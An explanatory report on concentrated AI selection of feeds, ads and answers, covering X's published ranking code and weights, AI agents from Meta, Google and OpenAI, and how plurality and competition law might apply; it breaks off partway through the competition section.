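# Risks when a single AI selects a person's feeds, ads and entertainment

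## How one AI comes to select a person's feeds, ads and entertainment

Mediation is selecting, ordering, summarising or acting on content between its producer and its recipient. Editors and schedulers once did most of it by hand, but online, software does it. For about two decades, different companies handled different parts, with a social network ordering the feed, a search engine ranking web pages and a streaming service suggesting films. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it practical for one company to do nearly all of these tasks. They have also added two jobs that barely existed before 2022, answering questions in full sentences and using websites on a person's behalf.

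The operator is the company that runs such a system and sets its objectives. An assistant is an AI system that answers, recommends or acts for a person who addresses it in ordinary language. A recommender system picks and ranks items for a user without needing a request, usually by predicting which ones they will click, like or keep watching.

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, acquired the social network X (formerly Twitter) and said that the two would combine their data, models, computing power and distribution. The same company therefore runs the feed, the ads and the chatbot that a person uses on X. At breakfast, for example, a person might scroll through a few dozen posts ordered by X's recommender, with an ad for running shoes between two of them. At lunch the same feed might show a clip from a marathon, and in the evening the person might ask Grok which shoes to buy. Grok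 can read the timeline of a user who connects an X account, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026), so the marathon clip may influence its answer.

### One operator, one model, one assistant

It is easy to call all of this "one AI", but the phrase covers three different arrangements.

One operator can run separate models for the feed, the ads and the chatbot, each trained on different material, that still share a pool of data and a set of commercial goals. X mostly fits this description, although its publicity makes it sound as if Grok does everything.

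The same trained model, or a close copy of it, can also answer questions, label posts and write recommendations. If the model has a value slant (a consistent tendency to favour some moral or political positions in what it says, selects or leaves out), the slant will appear in all three. Rival apps that rent the same model will also share its slant, so ownership is a poor guide to where a slant will appear.

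An assistant can also act across other companies' services. It reads mail that one firm stores, compares prices at another firm's shop and summarises a third firm's news. Even if its operator owns none of these services, the person reaches them all through a single intermediary, and competition among shops does little good if the assistant only ever uses one.

A company can have any of these without the others, so proof that one firm owns both a feed and a chatbot does not show that the same model runs both.

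### How the software chooses

A recommender must choose from millions of items in a fraction of a second, so it works in stages. First, a method that takes little computation gathers a few thousand candidates. A more computationally intensive model then predicts how likely the user is to react to each candidate in various ways, and a formula turns those predictions into a score. The system sorts the candidates by score, applies some rules about repetition and forbidden content, and shows the top of the list.

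An assistant that answers from the web rewrites a person's question as one or more search queries, retrieves pages, and passes excerpts from a few of them to a language model. The model writes one answer using those excerpts and what it learned in training. The assistant selects material at each stage, through how it words the queries, which pages it chooses and what it keeps from them in the answer. A page ranked eighth may be left out of the answer entirely, whereas a search engine would still list it.

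In agentic browsing, an AI opens, reads and acts on web pages for a user, who may never see those pages. The model receives a page as text or a screenshot and chooses one action, such as clicking, typing or going back. Software carries out the action in a browser where the user is already logged in, then sends the changed page to the model. This repeats until the model finishes the task or stops to ask for approval. An agent looking for a cheap flight might read twelve offers and report one. If it also has permission to pay, the user may not know which flight it chose until they see the receipt.

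### X's published ranking code

X is an unusually good case to follow step by step because xAI has published much of the code behind its main feed, For You, on GitHub. The releases began in January 2026. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) documents the 15 May version, and further releases followed in August and through the autumn.

The feed draws on two pools of posts. A store called Thunder holds recent posts and returns those from accounts the user follows. To find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, a component called Phoenix uses two neural networks. One turns the user's features and history of likes, replies and other actions into a list of numbers (a vector), and the other turns each post into a vector. The system then keeps the posts whose vectors have the largest dot product with the user's, a quick measure of how closely two vectors match.

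Phoenix ranks the combined pool with a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. xAI ported it from its open release of Grok-1, an early version of its language model, and adapted it for recommendation. The ranker is "Grok-based" only in that it borrows Grok's design, and it learns to rank posts from users' reactions. Bessi (2026), in *xAI - Recommendation System deep dive*, went through the May code file by file and found that the ranker uses sequences of engagement and numerical stand-ins for users, authors and posts. It has no access to what a post is about, so the Grok chatbot is not reading posts and choosing among them.

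For each post the ranker outputs a set of probabilities: that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, follow its author, mute its author, report it, and so on. The score is a weighted sum,

Score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)),

with positive weights for welcome reactions and negative weights for unwelcome ones. xAI's May documentation lists 15 actions, and Bessi counted 22 weighted terms in the code of the same release. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August release, puts the number at about sixty.

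The weights themselves became public in August. A like then had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. Take two invented posts, a holiday photo and a provocative opinion. If a user has a 10% chance of liking the photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, the photo scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.10. If the same user has only a 4% chance of liking the opinion but a 3% chance of replying, the opinion scores 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17 and goes above the photo. Now add one chance in a thousand that the user reports the opinion. That subtracts 0.234, the total turns negative, and the opinion sinks to the bottom. (The weights multiply predictions about one viewer. They don't count reactions that have already happened, so the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains.)

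xAI writes in its documentation that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Bessi's reading makes that hard to accept as it stands. The model learns the probabilities, but engineers set the weights, and engineers also choose which signals about the user and the author the model receives. The weights move, too. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, who reads each release with the help of Anthropic's Claude, traced the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, by which time a like had risen to 0.708. In October Elon Musk, who controls both companies, announced two more changes to the recommendation algorithm, and Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* (2026) reported that they would make it depend less on likes, reposts and replies. A new weight can re-sort everybody's feed without any change in what people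 post or enjoy.

After the sum, the system makes several adjustments. In the August version, each further post by the same author keeps less of its score (62.5% for the second, 43.75% for the third, never below 25%). Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. The system can raise one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place, to test whether anyone likes it. A variety step then weighs each post's score against its similarity to other posts; in May, Bessi had found this step only behind an experimental switch. Fifty posts remain, and visibility rules, which are stricter for strangers' posts, remove some of them. The user gets 35. Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* (2026) that the August release also included the code for the filters.

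Grok, the language model, plays an indirect part in this. A separate service called Grox classifies the content of posts. According to Aras in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, it returns a quality score, a description, topic categories and a "slop score" for each post. Replies get a grade from 0 to 3. Bessi reports that Grok supplies the list of current topics that one of these classifiers uses, while the ranker operates independently.

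That separation may be ending. Mick reports that in the December release, the feed looks up Grok's labels for the top 200 candidate posts, including a label for posts that fish for replies. X says that predicted replies to such a post no longer count towards its rank. The final switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could only bet that the change is live. If it is, a language model's labels now affect where posts appear in the feed, and X has moved some way from running many separate models towards using one model for several functions.

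#### Where the ads come from

Ads come from a separate source, and neither the transformer that ranks posts nor anything else in the public code ranks them. Bessi infers that a private auction model does, which would match the practice at other large platforms. xAI has published the blender, the module that decides where an ad goes after another system has chosen it.

The May code contained two versions of the blender. One keeps the posts in ranked order and looks for ad slots with no risky post on either side. The other sorts the posts into safe and unsafe groups, puts a safe post on either side of every ad, and spreads the remaining posts around these clusters. The second version was the default by August, so ad placement can change a post's position after the ranker has ordered the feed. Advertisers can also block particular authors or keywords, but in that case the system drops the ad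 and leaves the post where it is.

How X picks ads is much less clear. X announced a rebuilt ad platform on 30 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *X rebuilds its entire ad platform from scratch in a 20-year first* (2026), and Social Media Today reported that the platform uses xAI's latest models for targeting and performance. xAI's models therefore very probably rank ads on X, but outsiders cannot tell whether they share anything with Phoenix other than their owner. In January, PPC Land reported that Musk had promised to release "all code used to determine what organic and advertising posts are recommended". An anonymous guide to the August release, *What's missing*, still lists the ads auction among the omissions, along with the instructions that Grox gives to Grok, several severity cut-offs, the method for assembling a user's history and the trained numbers inside Phoenix.

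The trained numbers are probably the most important omission. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment on the January release by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argued that political bias has moved out of the visible code and into the model. By its account, populist and far-right posts provoke more reactions, and the model learns to favor posts that provoke reactions, so it promotes more such posts. The mechanism is plausible, and nothing in the weighted sum would prevent it, though the heavy penalties for predicted mutes and reports work against it. Finding the size of the effect, or even its direction, takes an experiment on the live feed, because neither can be determined by reading the code.

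### How far Meta, Google and OpenAI have gone

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, recommends the posts and short videos on them, and sells the ads. On 8 September 2026 it added a personal agent, Muse, which Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half. Muse came to Instagram in November, so people can now consult it in the same app that shows them their feed and ads. Meta still has no widely used search engine or browser. Muse's presence in Instagram does not necessarily mean that it orders the feed there, since Meta's recommender systems were doing that long before Muse arrived.

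Google covers more of the list. Its Gemini models write answers in Search, and Gemini in Chrome can read the page a person has open and carry out some tasks on it. YouTube recommends entertainment, and Google sells the ads on Search, YouTube and many sites it doesn't own. It has had no large service for posts between friends since it closed its social network Google+ in 2019. A person also can't tell from a Gemini button beside a video which model chose the video or the ad that played before it.

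OpenAI started with an assistant and no media of its own. ChatGPT answers questions, searches the web and, since early 2026, shows ads to some users. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and they became available on 2 December to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026). OpenAI has no social network or video service on the scale of Instagram or YouTube, so it does not rank the feeds where most people spend their time. It has influence over shops, inboxes and news sites as an intermediary between them and the user. This makes OpenAI the clearest case of one assistant acting across other companies' services, whereas Meta, Google and X each appear from the public record to be a single operator with many models.

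### What the combination adds

Each of these services has its own risks, and putting them under one operator adds more, starting with the data it can combine. A feed records what a person lingers on. An assistant records what they ask, which often includes things they wouldn't post or "like" in public, such as a symptom, a debt or a doubt about their marriage. An agent adds their mail, calendar and purchases. An operator with all of this data can use a worry someone typed to the assistant to choose which ads they see. X's code shows part of this pooling. Aras found that the ads system receives the user's country, language, IP address, device identifiers and mobile advertising ID, and that the feed's code has a step for attaching a guess at the user's gender. The public code doesn't show whether conversations with Grok reach the feed or the ads. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would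 use people's conversations with its AI to personalise both content and ads.

Using separate services also gives a person an unplanned check on each one. Suppose that a search engine, a social feed and a news app each have a 10% chance of omitting an important story. If their omissions are independent, a person who uses all three misses the story about once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If one model makes all the selections and repeats the same mistake, the chance is one in ten. Real services are never fully independent, because they use the same news agencies and compete for the same clicks, so relying on one model adds less risk than this arithmetic suggests. The added risk is smaller still if one operator runs several models that err in different ways, unless the operator gives them all the same rule. But when every service omits the same story, the person also loses the chance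 to notice a discrepancy between two sources, which is often the only hint that something is missing.

A conflict of interest in one function can affect another. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. Paid placement in an answer may be harder to recognise than an ad between two posts. A person who asks Grok which running shoes to buy wants advice, but the operator now has a financial interest in the answer. Musk's statement shows this incentive, but it is not evidence that any answer changed. X's ad blender is a better documented but much milder case. It changes the order of other people's posts to suit advertisers' preferences about which posts appear next to their ads, although nothing in the public code lets an advertiser buy a higher score for an ordinary post.

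Finally, the system learns from tastes that it has helped to form. X's ranker learns from users' actions, but users can react only to posts that an earlier version of the ranker selected. A single recommender already has this problem, and the loop gets longer and harder to notice when one operator runs several functions. The assistant suggests an account, the person follows it, its posts enter the pool from Thunder, the person likes a few of them, and Phoenix starts to retrieve similar posts by strangers. The system records each step as the person's own preference. When separate companies run the services, a person's behaviour on one gives a rough indication of what they like when the other isn't steering them, which a single operator lacks. X's penalty for repeated authors, its trial slot for small accounts and its variety step all work against narrowing, but only within one feed and at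 strengths the operator sets. A user who turns to Grok for something different may get suggestions drawn from the same timeline.

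## The case for media plurality law

Supporters of media plurality law look beyond ordinary business regulation because a company could build everything described so far without owning a newspaper, buying a rival or overcharging customers. Media plurality is the legal and political aim that no single owner or voice should dominate what the public reads, hears and sees. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, uses a two-part definition that does not mention prices or the abuse of a market: diversity in the viewpoints "available and consumed, across and within media enterprises", and preventing any one owner or voice from having too much influence over public opinion and the political agenda.

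### Power over opinion without a newspaper

Legislators limited media ownership because they feared what *Between the cracks* (Seipp, Helberger and colleagues, 2024) calls "opinion power", the ability to influence how individuals and the public form their opinions. On this view, concentration is dangerous in itself. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, a research centre at the European University Institute in Florence, follows the legal scholar Edwin Baker in holding that the danger exists "regardless of actual abuse of market power". Acting only after abuse can also be too late, because an owner who controls most of a country's news can behave well for ten years and then use that control in the week before an election, and a later fine would not change the result.

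Regulators could measure plurality by counting owners because whoever owned a printing press or a transmitter also decided which stories went out. The European Media Freedom Act, the EU's 2024 media law, comes close to identifying selection itself as the concern. It defines editorial responsibility as "effective control" over the selection and organisation of programmes or press publications. The definition covers only media services, but an AI assistant that reads ten articles, drops seven and merges the rest into a paragraph exercises very similar control.

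*Who Owns the Answer* (Dragomir, 2026) attributes part of that control to alignment, the training and rules a developer uses to shape what a model will say, refuse, emphasise or treat as authoritative. Dragomir calls this "infrastructural editorial power". The people who exercise it do not commission reporting or follow a journalistic code, yet their decisions affect which sources and arguments reach the user.

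In some respects an operator is better placed than a newspaper proprietor. A reader can compare two front pages at a newsstand, whereas an assistant gives its answers one at a time, in private, and words them differently for each person. The operator may also be the subject of the news. Suppose a parliament is debating a bill to restrict assistants, and a voter asks an assistant whether the bill is any good. The company that the bill would restrict then supplies the voter's summary of it. The company could benefit without saying anything false if the summary gave slightly more space to the bill's drawbacks than to its benefits.

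In other respects, the comparison with a media proprietor makes the argument look stronger than it is. Much of a newspaper's power to set the agenda comes from showing people stories they didn't ask for, whereas people ask an assistant about things they already have in mind. A model that leans left on one topic and right on the next also hardly amounts to a "voice". The case is therefore strongest against an operator that also runs the feed, where people do see stories they didn't ask for, and whose models share a consistent slant. It also assumes that people get most of their information this way, which needs to be measured.

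### Thousands of outlets, one selector

External pluralism is diversity between separately controlled outlets, and internal pluralism is diversity of views within one outlet. Britain's national newspapers, each with its own politics, are an example of external pluralism. The BBC, which has a duty of impartiality, aims for internal pluralism.

Exposure diversity is the range of sources and views that a person actually encounters. In 1999, the communications scholar Philip Napoli distinguished it from source diversity and content diversity, which both describe what is on offer. Natali Helberger later argued for making exposure diversity a policy goal.

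A single selector can reduce exposure diversity while leaving the supply untouched. Take a country with 2,000 news outlets and 2,000 different owners. External pluralism could hardly be higher. If the assistant that most people use draws its answers from the same dozen outlets, the other 1,988 still publish and still appear in the ownership statistics, but they reach very few of that assistant's users. (How narrow real assistants' sources are is an empirical question.)

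More accurate answers would not solve this. Dragomir gives the example of a person who asks what parliament passed yesterday and gets a correct summary that cites only a government press release. The person misses the independent reporting, the opposition's reaction and the expert analysis.

Over time, low exposure can also reduce the supply of good journalism. In *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion for Germany's state media authorities, Oster and Busch (2026) describe a downward spiral in which AI answers rely on good journalism but take away the visits that fund it, making it unprofitable.

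If one assistant selects what a person sees, adding another outlet to the 2,000 already available will not help much. People would need either several assistants under separate control, preferably running different models, or one assistant with some variety built into its answers. The second option is called internal pluralism, and a legal duty to provide it is the most distinctive remedy plurality law offers and the hardest to defend.

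### What existing law would catch

#### Human rights law

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information. Its text does not mention pluralism, but the European Court of Human Rights derived a duty of pluralism from it. In *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012), a company had won a national television licence but waited nearly ten years for frequencies to broadcast on. The Court found a violation and held that states must put in place a legal framework that guarantees effective pluralism. Article 11(2) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights reads in full: "The freedom and pluralism of the media shall be respected."

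These provisions bind public authorities, so a user who finds an assistant one-sided has no direct claim against its operator under Article 10. A claimant would have to argue that a government broke its own duty by leaving assistants unregulated. The Court developed that duty for broadcasting, where the state allocates frequencies, and would have to extend it considerably to cover chatbots. For now, the two articles are more useful as a defence for governments that choose to legislate.

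#### The European Media Freedom Act

Article 22 of the Act requires every EU member state to have rules for assessing "media market concentrations" that could significantly affect pluralism and editorial independence. This assessment must be separate from competition review. The authority has to consider the effect on public opinion, the online environment, the parties' other business interests and whether the companies would survive without the deal.

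The test applies to a merger or acquisition that involves at least one media service provider or one "online platform providing access to media content". It is uncertain whether an assistant alone is such a platform. The Act borrows its definition of an online platform from the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services, under which a platform stores information that its users provide and disseminates it to the public. X, Instagram and YouTube do this, but a chatbot that writes a private answer for one person arguably does not. The Digital Services Act defines search engines separately. During the negotiations, media associations asked for very large search engines to be explicitly included, in a statement published by the European Publishers Council, but the final definition does not name them. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom nevertheless reads it as covering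 search engines. If OpenAI bought a newspaper, the test would apply because of the newspaper, but it might not apply if OpenAI bought another chatbot company.

The test does not yet exist in much of Europe. Article 22 took effect on 8 August 2025, but the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *Monitoring Media Pluralism in the European Union* (2026) shows that nine of the 27 member states did not have even a draft law in May 2026. In France, campaigners took the matter to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which said in March 2026 that it could not compel France to implement the Act.

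Where no national assessment takes place, the European Board for Media Services, a body of national regulators, can publish an opinion but cannot block a deal. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom describes the Board's first two interventions. In April 2026 the Board opposed the sale of Ringier's Hungarian titles to Indamedia, a group that many considered close to the government of the day. It then declined to give a formal opinion on the Belgian publisher Rossel's purchase of its rival IPM because it regarded the case as essentially national, although the purchase would leave Rossel with sole or joint ownership of every French-language printed daily in Belgium. The Board would probably not regard a deal involving a large assistant as national, since the same product serves every member state. Ferrari (2026), in *Recent European media merger reviews show watchdogs looking beyond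 market power*, sees a shift from market power alone towards opinion power in the first German and Belgian reviews, but adds that they offer only limited guidance.

#### The UK public interest test

In the UK, ministers can intervene in a media merger on public interest grounds. As Ofcom's *Measuring media plurality* explains, the merger must involve a broadcaster or a print newspaper and meet certain thresholds, and Ofcom then advises on whether it would harm plurality. (In 2025 the government moved to bring online news publications into the regime.)

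The best-known case began in December 2016, when Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox offered to buy the 61% of the broadcaster Sky it did not already own. Murdoch's family trust also held the largest voting stake in News Corp, which publishes *The Times* and *The Sun*. The European Commission cleared the deal on competition grounds in April 2017, but the deal also faced a plurality review. 21st Century Fox argued that the evidence supported "entirely different conclusions" from Ofcom's, even under Ofcom's own measurement framework. The Competition and Markets Authority, which carried out the full inquiry, found in 2018 that the deal would give the Murdoch family too much influence over public opinion and the political agenda. The government was prepared to accept the purchase if Sky News went to a different owner, but Comcast outbid Fox for Sky.

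Fox/Sky is good evidence for the central claim of plurality law, that a deal can be harmless to competition and still concentrate influence. The plurality test is much less help against an AI assistant, because it would apply if the assistant's operator bought Sky News, but not if the operator answered half the country's questions about the news and bought nothing. Ofcom's *The future of media plurality in the UK* lists online intermediaries' control over the prominence of news among the risks that the existing rules do not cover.

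#### Germany's rules for media intermediaries

Germany comes closest to regulating selection itself. Its interstate media treaty, the Medienstaatsvertrag, defines a media intermediary as a service that gathers, selects and presents other people's journalism without turning it into a publication of its own. The rules apply to intermediaries that average at least one million users a month in Germany. Section 93 requires them to publish the main criteria by which they select and rank content, and how those criteria are weighted. Section 94 prohibits them from systematically departing from those criteria, without good reason, to favour or disadvantage a journalistic offering, and from using criteria that unfairly hinder such offerings. These rules protect publishers from unfair treatment but do not entitle readers to a varied selection.

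These rules only partly cover an assistant. Oster and Busch conclude that an AI-generated answer usually counts as the operator's own content, while the links beneath it lead to other people's. The intermediary rules on transparency and non-discrimination therefore apply to the links, but not to how the operator chose what to put in the answer, which is the part people read. The operator is liable for the answer under general law, as a publisher would be.

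It is also doubtful whether section 93 can be enforced against companies based outside Germany, which include most of the large operators. *Vorschläge und Optionen für ein Maßnahmenpaket zur Sicherung der kommunikativen Grundlagen* (2025), a paper of reform options from the German states' joint broadcasting commission (Rundfunkkommission), refers to a case on this issue then before the EU's Court of Justice.

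#### US broadcast ownership limits

The United States limits how many broadcast stations one company may own. In 2004 Congress set the national television cap at 39%, the largest share of households with television that one company's stations could reach. Other rules restrict ownership within a single local market. The Federal Communications Commission, which enforces these limits, reopened the question of changing the national cap in 2025.

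These limits apply only to companies that hold a broadcast licence, and their traditional justification is that the airwaves have room for only so many stations. An AI assistant needs no licence, so the cap would not apply even if the assistant reached every household in the country. Any attempt to extend the cap to assistants would face First Amendment objections.

### Growth without a merger

Article 22 and the UK test respond to mergers and miss companies that grow by adding features, as critics of plurality law often complain. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom points out that existing concentration, a company's own growth and the closure of its rivals all fall outside Article 22. Meta put its agent Muse into Instagram, and Google put AI answers above its search results, without buying another company. X and xAI combined through a transaction, but even that would probably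 not have counted if Article 22 had been in force. The Act uses the definition in the EU's merger rules, which depends on a change of control, and Elon Musk controlled both companies before and after. The Media Reform Coalition, a British campaign group, notes that Ofcom raised the problem of growth without mergers in 2010, in its report on News Corp's earlier bid for Sky.

Another limitation of a merger test is that it measures how much a deal would change a company's influence, not how much influence the company already has. When the owner of the *Daily Mail* bought the *i* newspaper, Ofcom calculated that the owner's share of news use would rise from 3.57% to 3.63% and saw no reason to object. That was reasonable for a group of that size. But Germany's media concentration commission, the KEK, used similar reasoning to clear the Italian group MFE's takeover of ProSiebenSat.1, then the country's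 second-largest private broadcaster, largely because the deal did not fundamentally alter the broadcaster's existing position. By that logic, a company whose assistant handled 70% of a country's questions about the news could easily get approval to buy a small newspaper.

But the criticism does not apply to all media law. Germany's intermediary rules apply as soon as a service is large enough. German law also presumes that a company has dominant power over opinion once its channels reach a 30% share of television viewing over a year, regardless of how it gained that share. The Digital Services Act requires Google to assess risks to media pluralism before it launches new features, according to Interface's *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026). A coalition of media organisations and campaigners has already used that law to complain about Google's AI summaries in Germany. Article 20 of the Media Freedom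 Act gives users the right to change default settings on devices and interfaces that control access to programmes, so it might cover an assistant built into a television.

None of these instruments allows action on the ground that one assistant's share of what people see has grown too large. Existing limits on share apply to older media, chiefly television. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that the KEK itself considers this inadequate now that audiences are moving to platforms that deliver content with algorithms and AI. Germany's Constitutional Court has also strengthened the case for standing limits by holding that merger control alone cannot secure diversity of opinion in broadcasting, according to the Media Ownership Monitor.

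### Whose share should count?

A limit on share needs a way of measuring share. Ofcom's main tool for comparing outlets across print, radio, television and the internet is the share of references. It surveys people about which news sources they use and how often, treats each use as one reference, and calculates

Share of references = references to one source ÷ references to all sources.

The framework covers only news and current affairs, so it leaves out entertainment and advertising, which make up much of what one operator can select for a person.

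Online, one company often produces a story and another delivers it. Ofcom's survey lets someone who reads a BBC article in Apple News name the BBC, Apple News or both. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Ana and Ben each read 10 news items a week, all through the same assistant. Cleo reads 20, all on the publishers' own sites. Together, the three read 16 items from a broadcaster, 10 from each of two newspapers and 4 from a local site. Cleo reads 8 of the broadcaster's items, 6 of Newspaper A's, 4 of Newspaper B's and 2 of the local site's.

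| Source (invented figures) | Counted by producer | Counted by intermediary | Both counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | – | 50% | 33% |
| Broadcaster | 40% | 20% | 27% |
| Newspaper A | 25% | 15% | 17% |
| Newspaper B | 25% | 10% | 17% |
| Local site | 10% | 5% | 7% |

If references are counted by producer, the broadcaster is the largest source, with 16 of 40, and the assistant doesn't appear. If they are counted by intermediary, the assistant has 20 of 40 and the broadcaster has only Cleo's eight visits. If everyone names both the producer and the intermediary, there are 60 references for 40 items, and the assistant's share drops to a third. The Media Reform Coalition warned of this kind of double counting when Ofcom included intermediaries in its framework. A law with a 45% limit would apply to the assistant only if references were counted by intermediary, and the other two methods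 would put nobody over the limit.

Ofcom has also developed a "share of attention" measure, which first works out how each person divides their own news use and then averages across people. The assistant has 100% of Ana's and Ben's attention and none of Cleo's, so its share is 67%. This seems the better measure for this risk because it gives more weight to people who depend on a single source, and Cleo's heavy reading doesn't widen what Ana sees.

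Ofcom has considered asking separate questions about who produced the news and how people reached it, which would give the first two columns side by side. That looks like the right approach, but it relies on people remembering the answers. Reuters Institute research cited by Ofcom found that less than half of online users could name the news brand behind a story they had reached through search or social media. An assistant that merges five outlets into one paragraph will probably make the brands even harder to recall. Tracking software doesn't rely on memory. Ofcom used it on 13,000 people in autumn 2021 and found that 49% of their visits to news articles were direct and 28% came through intermediaries. But the software counts only visits, so it misses people who are satisfied with the assistant's answer and don't visit an article.

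### Proposals to extend plurality law to AI

Dragomir would start with better measurement. Ownership records leave out relationships such as Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products, which runs to 2032 and gives neither company control of a newspaper. Dragomir would have regulators map five layers of the system: training data, models, computing power, interfaces and alignment. They would begin with the assistants' answers, which outsiders can observe. A coordinating body would regularly ask each major assistant a standard set of questions, in every national language, on topics such as elections, courts, local government and health. Auditors would record whether each answer cited anything, whether the citations were clickable, what kind of source they led to and whether any local outlet appeared. The results could help authorities apply Article 22's reference to the "online environment".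 Dragomir drew up plans for seven countries but collected no data for them, so the method still needs a trial.

German proposals are more specific about duties. In October 2025 the Rundfunkkommission suggested treating some AI services as media intermediaries and creating a new category for those whose output amounts to content of their own. The possible duties included naming and linking sources, checking answers for plausibility against reliable sources, and taking responsibility for AI-generated content. For intermediaries in general, the commission also raised the idea of banning them from favouring their own content and fixing the ratio of organic to non-organic items in search results and feeds. These two rules matter most for an operator with both an assistant and a feed, which could otherwise send people from one to the other.

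In April 2026, die medienanstalten (2026), the joint organisation of the state media authorities, also recommended considering a separate legal category for AI-generated content. In June, the opinion by Oster and Busch proposed more detailed rules for AI search engines. These would require operators to disclose how they select and rank sources, prohibit discrimination against journalism and make especially trustworthy providers easier to find. They would also end the odd situation in which the intermediary rules cover links but not AI-generated answers.

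*Restricting Platform Creep* (Arun, 2026) covers a much wider set of problems. Arun uses "platform creep" to describe three developments: platforms use algorithms and AI to control more of how people communicate, large companies gain influence over institutions such as the press and universities, and they also influence the debate about their own regulation. Arun argues that antitrust law can curb one firm's power but cannot deal with industry-wide practices or with political influence that weakens the law. The proposed remedies range from structural regulation and privacy law to stronger cultural institutions and protection for regulators. Arun's analysis helps to explain why a well-drafted plurality rule might fail in practice. However, it is harder to turn into a statute, and its case studies are Facebook, TikTok and Twitter, not an AI assistant.

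### Would regulators have to judge content?

If the law requires internal pluralism, an assistant asked whether the minimum wage should rise must reflect a range of views in its answer, and somebody must decide which views to include and how much space to give each. If an official decides, the state gains influence over the answers that the law was supposed to protect from domination.

In 2012 Moldova's regulator revoked the licence of NIT, a national television channel that favoured the opposition Communist Party, after repeatedly finding that its news breached the rules on pluralism. The channel complained that the authorities had silenced it for criticising the government. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the revocation did not violate Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Internal pluralism duties can therefore survive a court challenge, but a government's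 opponents may still worry that the duties will be used against them.

The proponents' argument that an assistant edits also strengthens its operator's claim to editorial freedom. Article 4 of the Media Freedom Act forbids governments and regulators from interfering in the editorial decisions of media service providers. Oster and Busch accept that operators of AI search engines can generally rely on freedom of communication, and that any restriction must therefore be proportionate.

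Dragomir replies that an audit can look for patterns across many answers and need not certify that any single one is true or balanced. If an assistant consistently cites government sources on contested policy questions and rarely cites independent media, that is a warning sign whichever side is right about the policy. Other warning signs are English-language sources for questions in another language, a disproportionate number of citations to publishers with licensing deals, and long answers without links. A regulator can count all of these without taking a position on the policies themselves.

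The reply is convincing for links, languages and commercial partners. It is weaker where counting depends on a prior judgement, since someone must decide which questions are "contested" and which outlets are "independent". Counting also misses slant in the prose. An assistant could cite ten varied outlets and summarise them all in a way that favours the same conclusion, and someone would have to read and judge the answers to detect this. Some of the German ideas need such judgements from the start, because plausibility checks and priority for trustworthy providers both involve deciding whom to trust. Germany's media authorities already make similar decisions when they select "public value" services for prominence on television interfaces, so this is feasible, but it still requires a regulator to judge content. Duties to cite, link, disclose and refrain from self-preference can mostly avoid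 such judgements, but a duty to balance what the answer says would depend on them.

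## The case for competition law

A competition authority can act against a dominant assistant without deciding which views belong in an answer about the minimum wage. It has to show that a company holds power in a market and uses it to keep rivals out. People who favour this approach think that most of the danger in having one assistant select a person's feeds, ads and entertainment comes from market power. They argue that as long as rival assistants can reach people and people can switch, an operator that fills its answers with paid suggestions or political opinions will lose users to one that doesn't.

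Either condition can fail, even when the rival has the better product.

### How market power spreads to an assistant

Most people keep the search engine or assistant that comes with their phone, so companies pay a great deal to be the default. Apple received an estimated $20 billion in 2022 for making Google the default search engine in Safari, according to *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026). For an assistant, the valuable position is a side button or a wake word, because the assistant it activates answers before the user has compared alternatives.

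An incumbent can usually outbid a newcomer for that position. Suppose, for illustration, that the owners of one brand of phone are worth $100 million a year to an assistant with no serious competitor. If a rival gets the button, the two compete, and the incumbent earns $40 million and the rival $30 million. The rival will pay at most $30 million for the button, while the incumbent will pay up to $60 million, the amount it would otherwise lose. The same reasoning holds whenever competition reduces the two companies' combined profit. An equally good rival will therefore lose the bidding, though a much better one might still win.

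Tying means making customers who want one product take another as well. A US court found that Google did this to publishers, in a case described below. An assistant would be tied in the same way if phone makers could get a popular app store only by also installing the store owner's assistant.

Self-preferencing occurs when a company uses one of its services to favour another. A search engine might put its own flight service at the top of the page. The practice could be more powerful in an assistant, since a spoken answer may mention only one service.

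Exclusive data is a less visible advantage. To answer questions about recent events, an assistant has to retrieve fresh pages from a search engine, which developers call grounding. The legal scholar Maurice Stucke, in *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas*, sees grounding as the main way Google's power in search carries over into AI. Search engines improve by learning from what people type and click, and Google collects as much of this data in 13 months as Microsoft would in 17.5 years. One analysis covered 3.7 million different phrases entered into Google or Microsoft's Bing over a week. Only about 2% appeared on both, while 4.8% appeared only on Bing and 93% only on Google. Rivals are weakest on rare queries like these.

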